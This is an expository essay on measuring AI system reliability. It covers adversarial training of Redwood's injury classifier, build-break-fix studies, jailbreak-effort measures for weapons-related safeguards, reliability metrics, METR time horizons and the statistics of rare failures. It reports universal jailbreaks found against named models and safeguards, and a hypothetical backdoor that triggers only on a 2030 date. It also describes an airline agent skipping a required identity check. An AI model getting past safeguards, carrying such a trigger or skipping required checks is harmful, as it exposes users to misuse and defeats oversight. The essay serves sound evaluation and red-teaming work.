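Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a much less favourable account. The team had originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. They still found failures by random sampling, and adversarial training had not eliminated blatant ones. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the software and produced a sentence in which a character dies instantly of a gruesome injury. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass the strict threshold.

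Blatant failures may have survived because the contractors rarely submitted any. Their instructions were to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a casual remark implying somebody had been killed the day before. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones. Redwood Research does not blame the contractors, and thinks rewarding them for the most blatant failures would have worked better.

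The classifier had also failed to learn from the attacks in its training data. With a cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted attacks as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most examples of this kind. The researchers think their models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-made attacks. They also suspect that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. That would make it more likely to flag similar text, but no better at recognising injuries elsewhere.

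Retraining the classifier more often might have helped. The researchers updated it only once during the third round, and the average time per successful attack then rose from 13 to 22 minutes. Many contractors had found simple tactics that they kept reusing. If the team had retrained after each small batch, those tactics would have stopped working sooner and the contractors would have had to look for other weaknesses.

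The team regretted the tone of its first announcement and added a note calling it "overly positive". A commenter on that announcement had already called doubling the attackers' effort a poor result, having hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Ziegler replied that the classifier was robust by the standards of ordinary models, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, compared with the 40 minutes it took with the software.

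The project was not a success, because the system still failed on ordinary stories and under attack. But the researchers don't treat this as clear evidence against the method, since their own choices could explain the failure. A team with a larger model, frequent updates and attackers paid to find the worst cases might have done much better, or might have found that the method doesn't work. Redwood concludes only that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting "while making lots of mistakes".

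Two findings still hold after the reassessment. A strict threshold can make failures very rare on ordinary inputs when false alarms do little harm, and training on attacks can roughly double the time that similar attacks take. The experiment does not show that attacking and retraining made the classifier robust to attacks in general or more reliable in ordinary use.

Ziegler also said in his interview with Filan that the definition of injury was so broad that the final tests depended on ambiguous cases. He would have preferred a narrow definition for measuring failures and a wider one for training, with a safety margin between them. The hospital could count only doses above the safe limit as failures, but train its filter to stop any dose near or above the limit.

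### Whether more rounds would help

Ziegler and colleagues identify *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) as the nearest precedent. In that study, people attacked an offensive-language classifier over three rounds of 1,000 examples each. Other researchers have used the same build-break-fix cycle on reading tasks, some for many more rounds.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of attacks on models doing natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Writers tried to make the model answer wrongly, and other people confirmed that the writers' own answers were right. The researchers also recorded how hard the writers had to work, an early use of attack effort as a measure.

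| Round | Confirmed model errors, as a share of examples | Average attempts per passage | Average seconds per confirmed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Wikipedia) | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 (Wikipedia) | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 (Wikipedia passages only) | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 |
| 3 (all passages) | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

Most of the improvement came between the first two rounds. Besides retraining on the attacks, the researchers switched to a stronger type of model and raised the number of attempts allowed per passage from five to ten. The higher limit alone would push up the average. Between the second and third rounds, the error rate on Wikipedia passages fell a little, while the time per error hardly changed. A model trained on all three rounds still answered only 44.4% of the third round's test questions correctly, where guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy on two older, non-adversarial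 tests was almost exactly what it would have been without the attacks, which matches Redwood's result on ordinary stories.

Three rounds may be too few to judge by. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a simpler version of the task, with only ten passages and two possible answers. Each round collected 550 statements from each of three groups. One group wrote statements without seeing a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. The researchers then tested the resulting models on questions that experts wrote without trying to fool any particular model.

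After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the best. By the twentieth round, the model trained on attacks against a constantly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The writers also fooled the updated model less and less often. These results support Redwood's view that it should have retrained more often, and suggest that three rounds might have been too few for the benefits to appear.

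The results are less encouraging about very high reliability. After training on about 700 examples for each passage, the best model was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because performance was levelling off. The gains from attacks did not extend beyond the passages people had attacked, since none of the three ways of collecting data gave a clear advantage on other test sets. The models were small and are now several years old, so current ones would score much higher, but the experiment is still useful for comparing kinds of training data.

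Gains do sometimes carry over. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for collecting attacks over many rounds. In one project, trained analysts spent four rounds trying to fool a hate-speech classifier. Its error rate fell with each round, and the final version scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. About half of the entries in the later rounds came with a minimally edited version that had the opposite correct label, which may have helped the classifier learn what makes text hateful instead of learning the analysts' habits.

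Kiela and colleagues also warn that if attackers concentrate on one weakness, the retrained model may forget what it learned in earlier rounds, so they recommend testing each new version on the attacks from every round. Attacks can also make the training data unnatural. In one question-answering project, training only on attacks made a model worse on ordinary questions, while training on both preserved its performance. Each round also tends to cost more than the last, because a better model is harder to fool.

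### Attack effort as a measure

Developers now judge the safeguards on commercial AI models by how much effort it takes to break them. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safety restrictions. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

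| Safeguard | Serious breaks | Attackers' queries | Breaks per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier design, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheaper two-stage version of the single classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The new design seems to have halved the rate of serious breaks, but the counts are small. If the first two safeguards were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time.

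The two-stage version and the single classifier had the same rate of breaks per query, but the time attackers needed suggests that the two-stage version is weaker. Attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found for the earlier design, and 100 hours on the only one they found for the single classifier. For the two-stage version, the average serious break took 33 hours. These averages cover different kinds of success, and the 100-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak.

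No attacker in the bounty programme, which paid people for successful attacks, found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and much effort. The final system, which also uses signals from inside the model, withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. That is much stronger evidence than Redwood had, but a different group with better tools might still break the final system, as happened with the two-stage version.

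The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also measures effort in money, by estimating what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for each of several commercial models. Its August results include many such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the testers found none, they give only a lower bound on the cost, which avoids suggesting that the model can't be broken. Other ways of calculating the costs changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

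The same tests show that improvement between versions can be uneven. Expert-guided testers had found universal jailbreaks on biological topics in Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5 no longer had them. In every other subject, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

All these figures describe how well a system resists particular people using particular tools for a set time. Redwood's final classifier lasted 26 or 44 minutes depending on whether the contractors had the software, and the researchers, who used different tactics, found more blatant failures than the contractors did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that the results of red-teaming, the general name for deliberate searches for failures, depend on who takes part, their instructions, their tools and the number of rounds, and that finding no problem does not show that the risk is low.

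The time attackers need to find a failure can't be converted into a failure rate in ordinary use, because attackers don't choose inputs in the same proportions that ordinary users do. Redwood's contractors could also write sentences that the story model was very unlikely to propose. Adversarial training doubled the time they needed to find a failure, but the measured failure rate on ordinary stories stayed about the same.

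Suppose a pharmacist spends ten minutes attacking the medication assistant and finds that it doubles the dose whenever a doctor uses a certain abbreviation. The developers should fix the fault, but the time it took to find it doesn't show how many patients it would have harmed. To estimate that, the hospital would have to count how often doctors use the abbreviation. If it appears in one instruction in 50,000, the fault affects one draft every 25 days. If the pharmacist searches for 40 hours and finds nothing, the hospital still can't use those hours to calculate a zero-failure bound on the wards' failure rate.

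Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely correspond to the two ways a failure can go uncorrected. Tests on ordinary inputs are meant to find failures too rare to turn up in training, and attacks are meant to find those that appear only when circumstances change.

No attacker can create some of those circumstances. Redwood Research gives the deliberately contrived example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees a Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. Someone who examined the model's workings might discover this, but could not produce a valid record to demonstrate it. The team therefore hoped to develop "relaxed" adversarial training, in which an attacker can describe the kind of situation that would cause a failure without constructing an example.

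## What to measure besides the average success rate

Two AI assistants that draft medication orders can each get 95% of them right and still fail in different ways. Suppose the first has an independent 5% chance of failing each time it drafts an order. The second always fails on the 5% of orders that are for patients with failing kidneys, and never on the rest. If each assistant drafts one order ten times, the first has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten drafts right. The second gets all ten right on 95% of orders and all ten wrong on the other 5%.

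The second assistant is easier to review, because pharmacists need only one draft of an order to see how it handles that order, and a few failures may be enough to reveal the pattern. It is also easier to restrict, since the hospital can send every order for a patient with failing kidneys to a pharmacist. No such rule works for the first assistant, whose failures have nothing in common. But the hospital could run the first assistant three times on each order and accept a draft only if at least two runs agree. If the failures are independent, the hospital would then accept a wrong draft on at most about 0.7% of orders. Rerunning the second assistant would just repeat its mistake.

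The average success rate gives the correct total number of failures, which is about 100 a day for each assistant at 2,000 drafts a day. But the hospital can't tell from the average which patients are at risk or what it can do to protect them.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues released a framework for measuring these differences in February 2026 and later revised it for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They divide the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The framework leaves out deliberate attacks, so attack effort remains a separate measure.

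Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. To measure outcome consistency, testers run each of T tasks K times and record p̂ₜ, the share of runs on task t that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, the first assistant scores 0.81 and the second scores 1. Chance inflates the score when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. Other consistency measures compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

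Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions. For the hospital, a rewording might be "MTX 15 mg wkly" in place of "methotrexate 15 mg once a week".

Predictability depends on whether an agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. Calibration measures whether the confidence matches the success rate. Testers sort N tasks into groups by confidence. If group b contains n_b tasks, with average confidence c̄_b and success rate ȳ_b, then

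calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right. Testers pair every success with every failure and calculate

discrimination = (pairs in which the success had higher confidence) / (all pairs).

An assistant that gives 95% confidence to every draft and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but pharmacists can't use its confidence to decide which drafts to check. Another assistant might give 99% to every correct draft and 90% to every failure. It is badly overconfident about its failures, but it has perfect discrimination, so pharmacists who checked only the 90% drafts would see every failure.

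Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall predictability score as one minus the average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where cᵢ is the confidence on task i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but accuracy can dominate it. The assistant that always states 95% confidence gets a score of about 0.95, even though it can't tell its failures from its successes.

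The safety score measures how often an agent breaks stated rules and how much harm that does:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × (average severity of a violation).

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent breaks several rules on one task, only the worst violation counts.

The overall score excludes safety and averages the other three dimensions, because including safety could hide rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent averages 0.80 on those three dimensions and causes severe harm on 1% of tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results on other dimensions can't offset a safety failure.

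But the safety score is also an average. An assistant that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1%. The hospital should therefore also count severe violations separately.

### How 15 models performed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

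Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, some with typos and abbreviations, and gave its tools a 20% chance of failing. In a separate test, they changed the tools' names and data formats. Afterwards, they asked the model how confident it was, and another language model checked for rule violations.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that used extended reasoning were generally more reliable than those that did not, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy.

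Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the computing resources they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

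Most models worked well when tools failed or formats changed, but many were sensitive to harmless rewordings. This could matter on a hospital ward, where doctors word instructions differently.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. A hospital assistant's confidence could therefore be about right on average but still be a poor guide to whether a pharmacist should check a particular draft.

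The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were still wrong charges and refunds, which are errors of amount, like a wrong dose.

Faulty answer keys also affected the results. Accuracy was higher on the 26 checked tasks than on the full set of 50, and predictability was better for almost every agent. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

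The test covered only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. The researchers turned off most of the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

### What the overall score leaves out

A system that always fails has perfect outcome consistency. If it also reports zero confidence every time, it has a perfect predictability score. Its robustness is undefined because its ordinary accuracy is zero. The overall score therefore means little without the success rate beside it. The kidney example shows a similar problem in a mostly accurate system, because failing every such patient in the same way does not lower outcome consistency.

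Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be consistent, but point out that current models are far from this on realistic tasks, so rising capability hasn't yet removed the need to measure reliability. The consistency measure they use does become less useful as accuracy approaches 100%. At 95% accuracy, an agent's outcome consistency can be anywhere between 0.81 and 1, but at 99.9% it can't fall below 0.996. The hospital learns more about a very accurate system by looking at its individual failures.

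None of these scores is a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a failure rate requires an agreed definition of failure and stated operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents lack both. An assistant on a single ward can have both, so the hospital can estimate the assistant's failure rate directly. However, showing that the rate is very low takes far more cases than these benchmarks contain.

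### Success on every attempt

Pan and colleagues recommend reporting all-of-k success, the chance that a system succeeds on all k attempts at a task. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, then

all-of-k success = average of pₜᵏ over all tasks.

Benchmarks often report any-of-k success instead, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works. This suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep the best, but it would be dangerous for an assistant whose every draft goes to a patient. For the assistant that fails at random, any-of-10 success is almost 100% and all-of-10 success is 60%. For the one with fixed failures, both are 95%. Rabanser and colleagues found a gap between the two measures in their tests, which is another sign that the agents were inconsistent.

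Raising an observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, a better estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 126/252, or 50%, while 0.9⁵ gives 59%.

Real agents often combine fixed and random failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent's average success rate was near one half, but it always succeeded on only about a third of the tasks. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

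### How task length depends on the required success rate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

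METR (2026) models the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any required success rate p is then

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's results as posted by the forum user tdko. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures in March 2026 were about 12 hours and just over one hour. The last two rows below use the formula to extend these figures.

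| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | just over 1 hour |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | about 20 seconds |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizons five to eleven times shorter. At 99%, the formula gives the stronger model the shorter horizon, which is a good reason not to trust the formula at that success rate. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

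Even the 80% figures are sensitive to rare failures on easy tasks. A few unexpected failures had flattened Opus 4.6's curve of success rate against task length. When METR recalculated the model's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. If this is right, a model would be only slightly more reliable on a three-minute task than on a 25-minute one, whereas METR's formula predicts a larger difference.

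The longest horizons are uncertain for other reasons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that if these times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their growth rate would change much less.

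*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR has since added. Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

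Horizons also seem much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models in September 2026, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models more closely, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly and the companies' tasks are less clearly specified than a benchmark's.

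OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents contribute to the company's research. Using its data, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A team that knows only the 46% figure can't tell which kind of work to give the agents.

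### Whether a competent reviewer would accept the work

Experts may reject work that passes every automatic test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The maintainers objected to poor code quality and code that broke their projects' conventions.

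*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning accept it into the main code. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would treat failing them as grounds for rejection. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes every blocker earns a weighted score for qualities such as good tests, style and keeping to the requested change.

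Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, applies stricter criteria to larger tasks than version 1.1 did. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because both the tasks and the criteria changed, these drops don't mean that the models got worse.

A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. The share of solutions that clear the blockers is at least as high as the score, because those solutions can still lose points for lesser faults. A team deciding whether to trust an agent needs that share and a list of the blockers that the other solutions failed.

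The blocker rule would suit medication orders, because clear formatting should not make up for a fatal dose. It also requires reviewers to state their standard in advance, which the psychiatrists who rated AI replies to mental health messages did not do.

### Acceptance and later outcomes

Acceptance records what a reviewer thought at the time. In the hospital's first round, 96% of the drafts were acceptable, but pharmacists accepted 92.4%, and some of the drafts they accepted were dangerous. Wen and colleagues found that acceptance is even less informative once developers train on it.

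Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that reviewers missed. A software team can count how many accepted changes it later reverts and how many cause incidents. The hospital can count orders that doctors cancel, incidents that nurses report and patients who come to harm. Reversals usually come soonest and in the largest numbers, but many happen for reasons other than a mistake, such as a change in a patient's condition. Harm matters most, but it is rare, may take weeks to appear, and can be hard to trace to a particular order.

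Like counts of self-driving disengagements, outcome counts need exposure data. They also need a fixed follow-up period. If the hospital compares a version it installed last week with one it used all year, the new version may look safer only because its mistakes have had less time to cause harm. Following every accepted order for the same number of days would make the comparison fairer.

An agent can also reach a good outcome through a dangerous process. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no complaint or incident follows. An impostor could later exploit the same lapse, but only someone who reads the record of the agent's actions would notice it.

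The hospital therefore needs several measures, and each requires different work from its reviewers.

| Measure | What it shows | What reviewers must supply | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | Overall frequency of failure | Correct verdicts on a representative sample | Which cases fail, and how badly |
| Outcome consistency | Whether results vary between runs | Verdicts on repeated runs | Whether the consistent result is right |
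| All-of-k success | Chance of k successes in a row on a task | Verdicts on at least k runs per task | Performance on untested tasks |
| Robustness | Effect of faults, new formats and rewording | Realistic changes that keep the task the same | Effect of changes nobody tried |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | Verdicts to compare with stated confidence | Which particular outputs are wrong |
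| Discrimination | Whether low confidence picks out failures | Verdicts on both confident and doubtful outputs | Failures made with high confidence |
| Severity-weighted risk | Frequency and seriousness of violations combined | Rules, severity ratings and records of actions | Whether harm is frequent and mild or rare and grave |
| Task length at a given success rate | How difficulty limits dependable use | Human completion times and pass criteria | Very high success rates and other kinds of work |
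| Acceptance | Whether work meets an expert's standard | Stated criteria, including blockers | Faults the expert can't see |
| Later outcomes | Failures that emerge in use | Follow-up, exposure data and tracing of causes | Unreported, delayed or narrowly avoided harm |

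## How many reviewed outputs it takes to show a low failure rate

To show that its assistant rarely fails, the hospital has to check a random sample of drafts for failures. Suppose the pharmacists flag every failure and never flag an acceptable draft. (A later section drops this assumption.) Even then, they must read many drafts, because the number required is inversely proportional to the failure rate the hospital wants to show.

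### A test with no failures

If the assistant fails on each draft with probability p, and one draft's failure has no bearing on the next, the chance that n drafts contain no failure is again (1 − p)ⁿ. To use this as a test, the hospital chooses a failure rate it wants to rule out. It then has the pharmacists read so many drafts that an assistant with that rate would probably fail at least once. For 95% confidence, such an assistant must have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

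(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The hospital therefore needs about 3/p drafts without a failure, and n such drafts rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free outputs for 95% confidence | Failure-free outputs for 99% confidence | Reading time for 95%, at two minutes each |
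| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 10 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 100 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 10,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 100,000 hours |

The reviews in the bottom row would take one full-time pharmacist about 50 years. A large organisation could complete those in the middle rows. According to Littlewood, showing a failure rate of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ requires about 46,000. Littlewood also reports that engineers ran a test of the larger size on Sizewell B's protection software.

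A confidence of 95% means that at most one in twenty assistants with the unacceptable failure rate would pass the test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this assistant's rate is below the unacceptable one, because that chance also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe beforehand.

An assistant also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. Butler and Finelli distinguish the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one, and the formula above controls only the risk of accepting a bad one. An assistant that fails on average once in 2,000 drafts is twice as good as a target of one in 1,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 drafts without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The hospital could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but the pharmacists would then have to read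 about 4,740 drafts to support the same claim.

Many published safety tests are far too small to measure rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful outputs. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a model produces harmful output on 1% or 0.5% of such prompts. If all 520 answers are harmless, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

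Kaur audited eight test suites and concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Whether a single failure is stronger evidence than a perfect score depends on the failure rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 harmless answers provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer would, but at 0.01%, one harmful answer provides about 26 times as much evidence as a perfect score.

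### What a clean record predicts

The hospital cares more about the drafts that follow the test than about the test itself. Littlewood cites a result he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. If a system has run for some time without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again without failing.

A simple version of the argument starts from ignorance, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the next m drafts are all free of failures, after n that were:

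(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. Even if the pharmacists read 3,000 drafts without finding a failure, there would be only about a 50% chance that the next 3,000, which is a day and a half of use, contained no failures.

By the same formula, claiming a 95% chance of a whole year (730,000 drafts) without a failure would require reviewing about 13.9 million drafts and finding no failures. At two minutes each, the review would take about 460,000 hours. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the assistant could start from a more favourable opinion and claim better odds, but the claim would depend on those reasons as well as on the test.

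### Systems that are used rarely and tested quickly

Testing for the strictest targets takes impractically long, even without any human reading. Butler and Finelli's target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Engineers running one copy of a program that reliable should expect to wait 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years. A precise estimate requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer.

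They identify one exception. Let K be the number of inputs the system handles per hour, t the length of a mission in hours, P the permitted probability of failure per mission, and R the time it takes to test one input. The expected test time is then approximately

R × K × t / P.

Testing takes much less time when a system receives few inputs (small K) and each test is quick (small R). The middle column below gives Butler and Finelli's results for R = 0.1 seconds, with the same target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The last column uses two minutes of human reading instead of 0.1 seconds.

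| Inputs in use | Test time at 0.1 seconds each | Test time at two minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years | 1.4 billion years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years | 2.3 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years | 38,000 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years | 1,600 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days | 53 years |

At this level of reliability, human review therefore removes most of the exception's benefit. An AI system resembles Butler and Finelli's favourable case only if people rarely use it and a machine can check its answers. A system that calculates a shutdown sequence for a chemical plant might qualify, if a trusted simulator can check whether each sequence is safe. A chatbot that gives medical advice does not qualify, because people use it often and a machine cannot check its answers.

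Rare use still helps human reviewers when the target is less extreme. Suppose the hospital also has an AI system that plans how to move patients when a ward loses power, which happens once a month. If the hospital will accept one bad plan per century, the system may fail on one plan in 1,200. To rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence, reviewers would need to read about 3,600 plans, which takes 120 hours at two minutes each. For the medication assistant, one failure per century means one in 73 million drafts, and reaching the same confidence would take more than seven million hours.

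Realistic tests are hard to find for a rarely used system. A hospital that loses power once a month has only 12 real cases a year, so testers would have to invent nearly all of the 3,600.

### Starting again after an update

These calculations apply to a single version of the assistant, but the review loop produces a new version every round. Suppose the pharmacists have read 20,000 drafts without finding a failure, then find one, and the developers retrain the assistant to correct it. The 20,000 clean drafts came from the old version, so counting them as evidence about the new version assumes that it is at least as good.

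Littlewood advises against this, because a bad fix can be worse than the fault it removes. The cautious approach is to count only the failure-free use since the last change.

If the pharmacists read 1,000 drafts per round and the developers retrain after every round, the hospital can never rule out failure rates below 0.3%, even after ten years of review. If the pharmacists read all 56,000 drafts produced in a four-week round and found no failures, they could rule out rates above about one in 18,700. This would take about a dozen pharmacists working full time, and they would have to restart the count after the next update.

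Another problem is that repeated testing raises the chance of a lucky pass. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 drafts has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-draft test. If the developers produce 14 such versions and test each one, there is about an even chance that at least one passes. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

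Other changes to the configuration can also restart the count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) includes in the configuration the documents the model retrieves, its filters and the way the service routes requests. If the hospital rents its model from an outside company, the company could change some of these without the pharmacists noticing.

### What could justify keeping earlier evidence

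Discarding all earlier review results after a small change can be too cautious. If the developers add a rule that blocks daily methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis without changing the model, engineers can inspect the rule and work out which drafts it could affect. They can't narrow down the affected drafts this way if the model is retrained.

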